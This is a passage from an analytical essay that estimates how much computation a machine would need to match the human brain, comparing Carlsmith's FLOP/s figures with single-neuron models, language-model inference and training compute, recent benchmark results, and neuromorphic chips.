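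The brain's power supply is fixed at about 20 watts, so the more energy each operation takes, the fewer operations the brain can perform. If it uses 1e8 times the minimum energy for each bit it erases, it can erase only about 7e13 bits per second, far below the 7e21 that physics allows. Evidence that neurons waste energy is therefore a reason to think that the brain does less computation, and that a machine could replace it with fewer FLOP/s.

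The economic model GATE multiplies Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s by 10 to 100 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. That adjustment makes sense if AI programs need 10 to 100 times as many operations as the brain to do the same task, but the brain's low power consumption is no evidence that they do.

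## Could a machine match the brain with far less compute, or would it need far more?

A chip multiplies two 32-bit numbers in one operation, while a person takes several minutes with pencil and paper. In five minutes, at the usual firing rates, the person's brain produces roughly 3e12 to 3e13 spikes and 3e15 to 3e17 synaptic events. If the chip had the same advantage at every task, a machine that performed one FLOP every five minutes could do everything a brain does.

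Nobody believes this, because long multiplication is an extreme case. To multiply, a person has to read digits, remember the products of single digits and keep track of what to carry, all with circuits that evolved for seeing and moving. Most of the brain's activity during those five minutes is unrelated to the multiplication.

Neurons can multiply quickly when an animal's survival depends on it. A locust jumps away when something approaches on a collision course. According to Carlsmith's study for Coefficient Giving, researchers think the branches and cell body of one neuron involved in this escape take logarithms, add and multiply.

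For vision, the chip's advantage is much smaller. Hans Moravec found from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and he assumed each carries ten such results per second, which makes 1e9 calculations per second. The retina has roughly 100 million cells, so this is about 10 calculations per cell per second. At the same rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 1e12 calculations per second. That is a thousandth of Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, but hundreds of trillions of times more than one FLOP every five minutes. Moravec's estimate is probably too low even for the retina, which also anticipates motion and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

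### Does the brain do the same work many times over?

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that synapses are noisy, so the brain probably has to spread each variable over a very large group of cells. Digital memory is reliable, so a program might store one number where the brain uses many cells.

Recordings from living brains give some support to this. Activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten dimensions, so ten numbers are nearly enough to describe what all the neurons are doing. A network of 5,000 neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses that receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, handles 5e5 to 5e7 synaptic events per second. A program that tracked ten variables, and updated each one using all ten every millisecond, would need only 2e5 FLOP/s.

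However, ten numbers that describe the network now may not be enough to predict what it does next, which can depend on everything stored in its millions of synapses. Experimenters also usually record an animal doing only one task, and the same neurons may vary in other ways during other tasks. Carlsmith thought that describing networks with so few numbers could reduce the estimates a lot, and he put the idea at the top of his list for further work on the mechanistic method.

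A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produces rhythms that control muscles. A program could probably produce the same rhythms without modelling neurons. The exact synapse strengths don't seem to matter much. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, very different settings gave similar rhythms. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also make the transitions between rhythms smooth, and that most models can't reproduce these smooth transitions.

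Leaving out parts of the brain would save less than it might seem. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and a few people who lack one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence. But the cerebellum takes up only about 10 percent of the brain's volume and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. People without one also often have trouble controlling their movements, so a machine that has to do everything a brain does would need some replacement for it.

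In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Christiano suggested a different reason to expect a low figure. He estimated that the brain moves about 1e9 bytes per second over long distances and 1e11 over short ones. Nvidia's V100 chip moves about 3e11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 1e12 to and from its own memory. If the brain has a similar ratio of computation to communication, its computing capacity is no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. That assumption is the argument's weak point, because the ratio varies a lot even among chips. Ordinary processors do much less computation per byte than AI chips, so a comparison with them would give a far lower figure.

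### How quickly programs have improved

AI developers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computation. In pruning, they delete weights that contribute little to a trained network's output. In distillation, they train a small network to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. The reduction in compute was much smaller for running the model than for training it, because it still used 60 percent of the weights. Its developers also needed the large model to train the small one.

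The most relevant estimates for comparisons with the brain are of the compute needed to run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with models that anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After adjusting for the falling price of hardware, the compute required falls by a factor of about 3 per year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a factor of about 3.2 from the same line of research, based on a test of graduate-level science. Because that figure is based on few models, he combines it with three estimates from training to get 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

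*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports faster progress, with the number of weights needed for a given performance halving about every three months. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so at that rate it would fall about 16-fold in a year.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability vary even more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a reduction of about 3.5 times per year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10 times per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 came out about a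 month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute.

| Source | What falls, at fixed performance | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Running compute | 3 |
| Tadepalli | Running compute, combined with training estimates | 2.5 |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Number of weights | 16 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training compute | 3.5 |
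| Epoch AI | Training compute | 10 |
| MIRI | Training compute | 60 |

These rates measure the waste in earlier AI programs, not in the brain. They also can't continue forever, and the data don't show where they will stop. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a program that needs 1e15 FLOP/s today would need only 1 FLOP/s in 31 years. Most of the estimates also rely on benchmarks, which cover a small part of what people do and which developers can train their models to pass.

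*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains in training may come from growing compute budgets rather than new ideas. In one of its comparisons, which Epoch AI describes, a modern network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 1e15 FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. A single invention like this therefore looks like steady progress as budgets grow. Better training data probably account for much of the rest.

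Still, the estimates are good evidence that the first program to do a task rarely uses close to the minimum compute. If the compute needed to run equally capable programs kept falling 3-fold per year, then five years after a program first matched people at some job, another could match them with less than half a percent as much compute.

### What could set a floor

Christiano argues that there is a minimum amount of compute needed to match the brain, because the brain's method is probably within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible for at least one task that uses much of the brain. If the brain uses the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s on that task, a machine would need at least 1e13 FLOP/s. He expects almost any method to do reasonably well on some family of problems, and the brain performs so many tasks, on so many kinds of input, that it is likely to be near-optimal on a few. A few such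 cases are enough for the argument to hold even if evolution doesn't generally find efficient methods.

But the task that sets the minimum compute might be a strange one that nobody would buy a machine to do, such as predicting what a particular brain will do next. A machine that only had to write software, drive and hold conversations might need far less. Christiano's claim is therefore more convincing for a machine that must match the brain at every task.

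Broad knowledge sets another kind of floor, because a model needs weights to store facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Better reasoning can't produce such an answer. Even if a model can narrow the year to a span of five centuries, about 500 possibilities remain, so it must store about 9 bits to identify the right one. Earlier research found that a model stores 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so one founding year needs about two to five weights.

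Li found that larger models knew more, but that newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size. The number of weights needed for reasoning has fallen quickly, while the number needed for facts seems not to have fallen. But the need to store facts mainly sets a minimum for memory rather than compute. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted factual knowledge better than the number used per token. A machine can also keep its facts in an ordinary database and look them up with very few operations.

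Mathematical proofs would be the firmest basis for a floor on the compute needed, but we lack useful ones. Even Christiano's example of checking whether a logical formula can be true rests on a rough consensus among computer scientists rather than a proof. For many practical problems, the best proof shows little more than that a program has to read its input. By Moravec's figures, two eyes supply about 2e7 values per second, so reading them all would set a floor of around 2e7 operations per second, 50 million times lower than 1e15.

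### Trading memory for operations

A computer can look up stored answers instead of doing arithmetic, as with the table of 8-bit products described earlier, but such tables grow quickly as the numbers get longer. A table of products for all pairs of 32-bit whole numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 1.8e19. At eight bytes each, they would fill about 150 billion gigabytes.

To multiply two 32-bit numbers, a program can compromise between storing every answer and calculating every answer. It can split each number into four 8-bit pieces, look up the 16 products of pairs of pieces in a table of 65,536 entries, then shift the results into place and add them. This shrinks the table by a factor of nearly 300 trillion, but raises the work from one look-up to a few dozen steps. Children learn the same method with a table of 100 products, and multiplying two seven-digit numbers this way takes them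 49 look-ups and a lot of adding.

A look-up table that replaced a whole brain would have to store the right response to every possible history of inputs. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 1e148 possible 100-character messages, while the observable universe contains about 1e80 atoms. A table for conversations would need even more entries, one for each possible sequence of messages.

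The minimum FLOP/s for the brain's tasks depends on how much memory the machine may use. With unlimited memory, it is close to zero. With realistic memory, storing common results can still save a lot of computation, but a machine that meets new situations has to calculate most of its responses.

### Mechanisms that simple models leave out

A machine might also need much more than 1e15 FLOP/s, because simple models ignore many things that neurons do. For example, a neuron's branches can produce their own spikes, but some models treat the branches as wires that only carry signals to the cell body. One set of recordings in live animals found 5 to 10 times as many branch spikes as main spikes. Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that modeling such effects could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a simple sum of the inputs.

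Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the study, gave a reason to expect a smaller increase. A simple model that adds 1,000 inputs and then uses 10 FLOP to compute the neuron's response needs 1,010 FLOP in total. A model with ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and uses 10 FLOP to compute its own response, needs 1,120 FLOP, including 20 to add the branch outputs and compute the neuron's response. Since a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, the increase is at most about 11-fold.

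This assumes that the simple model processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, together they receive one per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP per millisecond at one FLOP per spike. If 100 branches each need a 10-FLOP update every millisecond, the total is about 1,000 times higher. So the answer depends on whether a program has to update the branches when little is happening in them.

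Other omitted mechanisms include slower chemical signals, many of which spread by diffusion, reach whole groups of cells and take seconds to act. Even if modelling these signals took 1,000 FLOP per neuron every second, modelling them across the whole brain would take less than 1e14 FLOP/s. Electrical connections between neurons are much faster, but researchers think they are less common and less important than chemical synapses.

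Learning also continues throughout life, so a machine that matches the brain must keep changing its weights. Carlsmith lists simple learning rules that take 3 to 5 FLOP per synaptic update, which fits within his range. Growing new connections probably adds little. In adult mice, 3 to 5 percent of the small spines on which many synapses sit disappeared and formed over two weeks. At 4 percent, a human brain with 1e15 synapses would replace about 3e7 of them per second, which would take only about 3e12 FLOP/s even at 100,000 FLOP each.

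More complex learning rules are harder to exclude. A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites old memories, but one that barely changes can't store new ones. Some models solve this by giving each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this would multiply the computation by 2 to 30. The program might have to update these variables often even if the synapse's strength rarely changes.

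Copying an unfamiliar design part by part adds a large overhead, as it did in the transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502. If nobody works out how the brain does its tasks, engineers might have to copy it in detail, using far more compute than the tasks require.

### Networks fitted to single neurons

The best-known evidence for a very high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single large neuron from the rat cortex. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 units, which by Carlsmith's estimate performs about 1e7 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons.

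Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. These let in much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so nearby inputs reinforce one another. When the researchers removed this effect from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

A study published in 2026 applied a similar method to human neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier version of that study, made computer models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons and trained the same three-layer design of network to imitate each one. They measured success with the AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. They then turned it into an index of complexity:

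complexity = ½ × log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC))

The index averaged 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network predicted both kinds well but the human ones slightly less well. The total surface area of a neuron's branches was the best single predictor of its complexity, and the human models' stronger NMDA effects also contributed. Because the network was the same size for every neuron, the results don't show how many more FLOP/s a human neuron would need.

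In *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, the Hebrew University's announcement of the published study, Steigman (2026) goes further and describes a single human neuron as having capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network. A neuron can be hard to predict without having those capabilities. Predicting a hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real neuron something that a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high estimate of the brain's compute, but according to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

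The brain's tasks also don't require predicting every spike to the millisecond, since the brain can't repeat its own spikes that precisely. And the first network was much larger than it needed to be, even for predicting spikes. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model designed to work more like a neuron. It matched the spikes of a detailed model of the same type of cell, using a few thousand adjustable numbers instead of millions. If 5,000 such numbers each take one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, 1e11 neurons need 1e18 FLOP/s. That is 2,000 times less than the first estimate, but still 1,000 times more than 1e15.

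Christiano also doubts the highest figures because the brain's energy supply is limited. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 1e20 molecules of ATP per second. At 2e21 FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power the equivalent of 20 FLOP. Christiano would bet that one FLOP takes at least 10 molecules, and is very confident that a machine needs no more than 1e20 FLOP/s to match the brain.

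### Showing what is enough and what is necessary

A programmer can show that some amount of compute is enough for a task by running one program that does the task with that amount. Showing that the amount is necessary is harder, because someone has to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of.

Computer scientists can prove a minimum amount of computation for a few simple tasks, such as sorting. A list of 1,000 different numbers can be in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). Comparing two numbers gives one of two answers, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the orders that are still possible. Sorting the list therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This proof covers only programs that sort by comparing pairs, and some programs instead put each number into a numbered bin. Nobody can state the task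 of reviewing a scientific paper precisely enough to begin such a proof.

Failed attempts to find a smaller program are weak evidence that none exists. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tried many simpler networks without success, but warned that a much smaller one might work. Three years later, other researchers found one. A program that did everything a brain can do at 1e15 FLOP/s would show that 1e15 is enough, but not whether 1e12 would also be enough.

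## What do language models show when compared with the brain?

Language models are the first programs to do a broad range of the tasks that people do with their brains, so they give more direct evidence than a synapse count about how much compute is enough for those tasks. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. If its developers publish its size, anyone can work out how many FLOP it uses per token.

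### Parameters and synapses

A parameter is any adjustable number in a model, and nearly all parameters are weights. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics, makes the usual comparison between the largest networks, which have 1e11 to 1e12 parameters, and the brain, which has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. At least one network is larger than that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8e12 parameters, so the brain has about 36 to 360 times as many synapses as *Kimi K3* has parameters.

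A parameter, like a synapse, sets how strongly one unit affects another, and learning in both cases consists largely of changing these strengths. The resemblance goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) credits them with accidentally laying the foundation for AI.

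But a language model can apply the same weight to every token, using it 10,000 times to read a document of 10,000 tokens. The brain can't move a set of synapses from one part of the visual field to another, so it needs separate synapses for each part.

A chip also reads the same value from a weight every time, even if the weight has only 4 bits, as most weights in Kimi K3 do. A synapse may store 4 or 5 bits, but it fails to pass on many of the spikes that reach it. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, while synapses change throughout life.

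A large model doesn't use most of its weights for any given token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 of them per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. It writes 62 tokens per second, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, so it uses weights 6.4e12 times per second. The closest equivalent in the brain is its 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. The brain's rate is 1.6 to 160 times higher, which is a smaller gap than the one between the number of parameters and the number of synapses.

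Some parameters are used in almost no arithmetic. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two tables that hold 197 billion parameters, in addition to the network's other 552 billion. The model looks up rows in these tables using runs of two to four tokens. The tables make the model a third larger but barely change the FLOP per token.

### Does a trillion connections hold more than a hundred trillion?

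In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any person. He thinks this suggests that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

He is right that a trillion weights can hold an enormous number of facts. But a person never comes across most of those facts, so even a perfect method of storing knowledge would not let them know them all. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an earlier Moonshot AI model, describes training a network with 1 trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, or more than 15 tokens per parameter. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 1e8 to 1e9 words by adulthood. A person with 1e14 synapses would therefore have at least 100,000 synapses per word.

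Much of the brain also deals with seeing, moving and running the body, and a quiz on facts doesn't test what the synapses involved have learned. Having many connections for each experience may also help the brain learn more from each example, which would be an advantage if experience is scarce. Hinton's comparison therefore shows that AI training packs a lot of text into few connections, but not that AI models learn more from each word.

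### The FLOP needed to write

Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per active parameter. Inactive parameters take up memory but add no computation (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

DeepSeek-V3.2 has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, according to DeepSeek. At 50 tokens per second it performs

2 × 3.7e10 × 50 = 3.7e12 FLOP/s

which is about 270 times less than Carlsmith's 1e15.

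This leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones and draws information from them. According to *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), attention in a standard model with L layers, each d numbers wide, adds 4LTd FLOP per token when the text is T tokens long. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers that are 16,384 numbers wide, so attention adds about 1 percent to its computation per token at 1,000 tokens of text and doubles that computation at about 98,000.

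Newer designs avoid most of this computation. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses the last 128 tokens and at most 512 selected entries from further back, however long the text is. Nvidia reports that a related change in DeepSeek-V4 cut the total computation per token by 73 percent compared with V3.2.

The same calculation works for any model whose active parameter count is public. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads. The table leaves out attention and assumes 50 tokens per second for models with no published speed.

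| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Compared with 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 50 | 1.6e12 | 625 times less |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 50 | 3.7e12 | 270 times less |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 62 | 1.3e13 | 78 times less |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 150 | 1.5e13 | 68 times less |
| 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 | 104 billion each | 62 each | 1.3e16 | 13 times more |

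These are the FLOP/s that the models perform. They are far below the ratings of the chips the models run on, because the chips' arithmetic units are mostly idle while a model writes for one user.

The table lists the speeds users happen to get, which no human task requires. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3 tokens per second. At that speed, DeepSeek-V3.2 would need only 2.2e11 FLOP/s. Generating tokens faster can also increase the computation per token. To speed up V4.1-Flash, a small helper network guesses the next five tokens and the full model checks them together. In the benchmark settings in vLLM's guide, the full model processes six positions to gain 3.51 tokens on average, so it does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic for each token it keeps.

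Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose DeepSeek-V3.2 writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer. At 50 tokens per second this takes about ten minutes, and the rate is still 3.7e12 FLOP/s. To produce both the reasoning and the answer in the six seconds that the answer alone would take, the model would need 3.7e14 FLOP/s.

Using many agents at once has a similar effect. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model of that name can coordinate more than a thousand subagents on one project. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but a thousand copies of Kimi K3 would perform more FLOP/s than Carlsmith's figure for one brain. It may be fairer to compare such a team with a group of people than with one person.

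### Training runs and lifetimes

A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP in 1e9 seconds, or about 30 years. This total roughly corresponds to a model's training compute, because people learn throughout their lives.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to compute how to change the weights. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was initially trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so that training took about 6 × 3.2e10 × 1.55e13 ≈ 3e24 FLOP, or three of these lifetimes.

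Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs passed one lifetime about four years before Grok 4.

Few developers publish how much compute they use for training, so Grok 4 probably no longer holds the record. For Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, researchers had to search company releases, leaderboards and popular downloads for models that might qualify. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1e27 FLOP for leading models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate assumes a cluster of chips with a combined peak of 4e20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, running for three months at 40 percent of that peak. A total of 1e27 FLOP would be more than 1,000 lifetimes of a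 brain's computation.

These ratios are as uncertain as the figure for the brain. With Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, a brain performs between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP in 30 years. Grok 4's training took five times the top of that range. So the models in the table need less than 1e15 FLOP/s to run, but the largest ones took more computation to train than a brain performs in 30 years, even on a high estimate.

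### Does evolution count as training?

One objection is that a lifetime is the wrong comparison. A baby is born with a brain whose layout and learning rules evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts with random weights. If evolution was part of the brain's training, the total is much larger, even without counting our animal ancestors. About 1e11 people have ever been born. If each had lived for 30 years, their brains would have performed 1e35 FLOP, 200 million times as many as Grok 4's training took.

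But a model doesn't start from nothing either. Its designers chose the network's structure and learning method after decades of experiments, many of which failed. People with evolved brains wrote its training text, which contains much of what they worked out over thousands of years. A comparison that counts evolution for the brain should also count this earlier work for the model.

Evolution can also pass on only a little information directly. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.2e13 bits, 2,000 times as many as the genome holds.

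Whether to include evolution depends on the question. To estimate what it takes to train one more mind from a working design, we should compare a lifetime with a training run. The difficulty of finding that design is a separate question, which calls for comparing evolution with the whole history of AI research. Nobody has good figures for either, and evolution wasn't aimed at finding an efficient route to intelligence, so the amount of search it took is weak evidence of how much was necessary.

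### Why training takes so much more

The training figures are high mainly because of the amount of text. Kimi K2 uses little computation per example, but it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.2e13 words, which is 12,000 to 120,000 times as many as Mordecki's estimate for a person. If it could have learned the same things from 1e9 tokens, its training would have taken only 1.9e20 FLOP, about 5,000 times less than a human lifetime.

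People also learn through their senses. Moravec's figures give 2e7 values per second for two eyes. Over 30 years, with eight hours of sleep a night, that comes to about 1.3e16 values, or more than 800 for every token in Kimi K2's training. Most of these values are repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, but someone who counts all the senses could still argue that the person received more data than the model. However, people blind from birth also learn language, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

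Hinton says people used to compare an MIT undergraduate, who can learn something new from a few examples, with a network that knew nothing beforehand. A trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and he thinks the gap between that model and the undergraduate is much smaller. This comparison is fair for someone who wants to use a finished model, but it doesn't explain why the model needed so much more text than the undergraduate did.

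Researchers now test this kind of learning directly with ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently an agent learns to deal with unfamiliar interactive environments. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 easily took first place. That ranking compares Opus 5 with other models, so it doesn't show how close the model is to a person.

### What have models matched?

If these models could do everything a brain can, we would know that the amounts of compute in the running-compute table are enough to match the brain. Three tests from late 2026 give some idea of how close the models are.

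The broadest of these tests is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours per project. An AI agent does each project from start to finish, and succeeds if its work is good enough that a client would accept it from a professional.

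When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what a client really wants, which may take several conversations.

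*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower and more difficult skill, using 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. Each has a numerical answer that is very hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. It could search the web and write programs, but got no hints from people. In several cases Chandra and colleagues first marked its answer wrong, then found an error in the expert's solution.

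No physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of these problems. But Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. In their experience, agents are still poor at judging which questions are interesting, or at switching to a simpler problem when the first is too hard.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on the third test, a simulated robotics benchmark called RoboDojo Sim, according to Anthropic, which ran the test itself. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6 percent. Results in robotics depend heavily on how the model controls the robot. In separate tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate controller that had already learned to move. Without such a controller, they could not control a humanoid robot. The controller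 does some of what a brain does, so its FLOP/s should be included in the total.

### How much compute was enough?

TheoPhysEval allows the clearest comparison with the brain, because Chandra and colleagues report how many tokens each agent used. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems. Over all 50, it read 12.8 million new tokens and wrote 23 million. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, it used 9.4e17 FLOP, or 1.9e16 per problem. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform 1.9e16 FLOP in 19 seconds.

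Chandra and colleagues stopped most unfinished attempts after eight hours, which is also about a working day for the expert. Averaged over eight hours, the model needed only 6.5e11 FLOP/s:

| | FLOP per problem | Average FLOP/s over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's brain, at 1e15 FLOP/s | 2.9e19 | 1e15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (27 of 50 solved) | 1.9e16 | 6.5e11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (49 of 50 solved), if it has 1e12 active parameters | 1.5e17 | 5.3e12 |

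OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-6 Astra, so the last row assumes a trillion active parameters, almost ten times as many as Kimi K3 has. Even then, it would need about 190 times less than 1e15 FLOP/s. The figures leave out attention, the programs that the agents ran (which could use only two ordinary processor cores), and the 990 million tokens that DeepSeek's model reread from stored results. If DeepSeek's model had recomputed all those tokens, it would have needed about 1.2e13 FLOP/s, still 85 times less than 1e15.

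This is strong evidence that 1e15 FLOP/s is far more than enough for this kind of physics calculation. It doesn't contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which has to cover every task the brain does.

The evidence from the Remote Labor Index is weaker because Anthropic's table omits the number of tokens Fable 5.2 used. A brain at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 9e19 FLOP in the 25 hours a professional took to complete an average project. A model with a trillion active parameters could process 45 million new tokens with that much compute. A single agent probably uses fewer tokens than this, but a large team of agents might use more.

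For robots, how soon a computation finishes matters more than how many FLOP it takes. *Robot-Use Agents*, an MIT blog post, lists the delay between commands as a main limitation of using language models to drive robots. If DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each command, it would perform 7.4e13 FLOP, which takes 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A person who trips has to react within about a tenth of a second. Doing the same reasoning that quickly would take 7.4e14 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's figure. A small controller, rather than the language model, could probably catch the fall with far fewer FLOP/s.

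### Why the rest of the brain's tasks remain open

Success at physics shows how much compute is enough for physics, but a different task might need more. Fable 5.2 failed at 141 of the 240 freelance projects.

Those failures don't show that the model needs more compute to run, either. It may just need better training. Fable 5.2 supports this explanation, since it scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, while Anthropic cut the price per token by a fifth. Price is only a rough guide to computation, and the newer model may have used more tokens per project. But the improvement fits the general pattern that the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling.

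Learning on the job is a harder case. A new employee gets better over months, partly through changes in their synapses. A model with fixed weights can only keep notes or reread what happened earlier. Suppose DeepSeek-V3.2 updated its weights after every token it wrote. At 6 FLOP per active parameter, this would take 1.1e13 FLOP/s, which is three times its normal rate and about 1/90 of 1e15. But today's training methods need far more examples than a person does. If the model had to go over each token 90 times to learn as much from it as the employee would, it would need 1e15 FLOP/s.

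## What does brain-inspired hardware show?

Language models usually run on chips designed for dense arithmetic, and most of those chips' multipliers sit idle when a model generates text for one user. Some engineers instead build chips that copy features of the brain, known as neuromorphic hardware. These chips are a useful test of FLOP/s because, if it captured everything that matters in a computer, a chip with a low rating could never outperform one with a high rating at the same task.

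### How the chips work

In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz attributes the brain's efficiency to two features that brain-inspired chips copy. The brain uses energy mainly in active neurons, and it stores and processes information in the same place.

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is the best-documented example. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its 120 small cores, each with its own memory and simulating up to 8,192 neurons. When a neuron produces a value other than zero, its core sends a message to the cores that hold the receiving neurons. Those cores look up the synaptic weights in their own memory and update the neurons. A neuron whose value is zero sends no message, so its synapses require no computation. The cores run without a shared clock, but they wait for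 one another at the end of each time-step.

Loihi 2 is fully digital, with 8-bit weights and spikes that can carry a number up to 32 bits long instead of a plain "on". SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, and its successor SpiNNaker2 are also digital, but they simulate neurons in software on many small, ordinary processors. IBM's NorthPole, another digital chip, keeps its memory beside its arithmetic units and uses low precision, but it doesn't use spikes.

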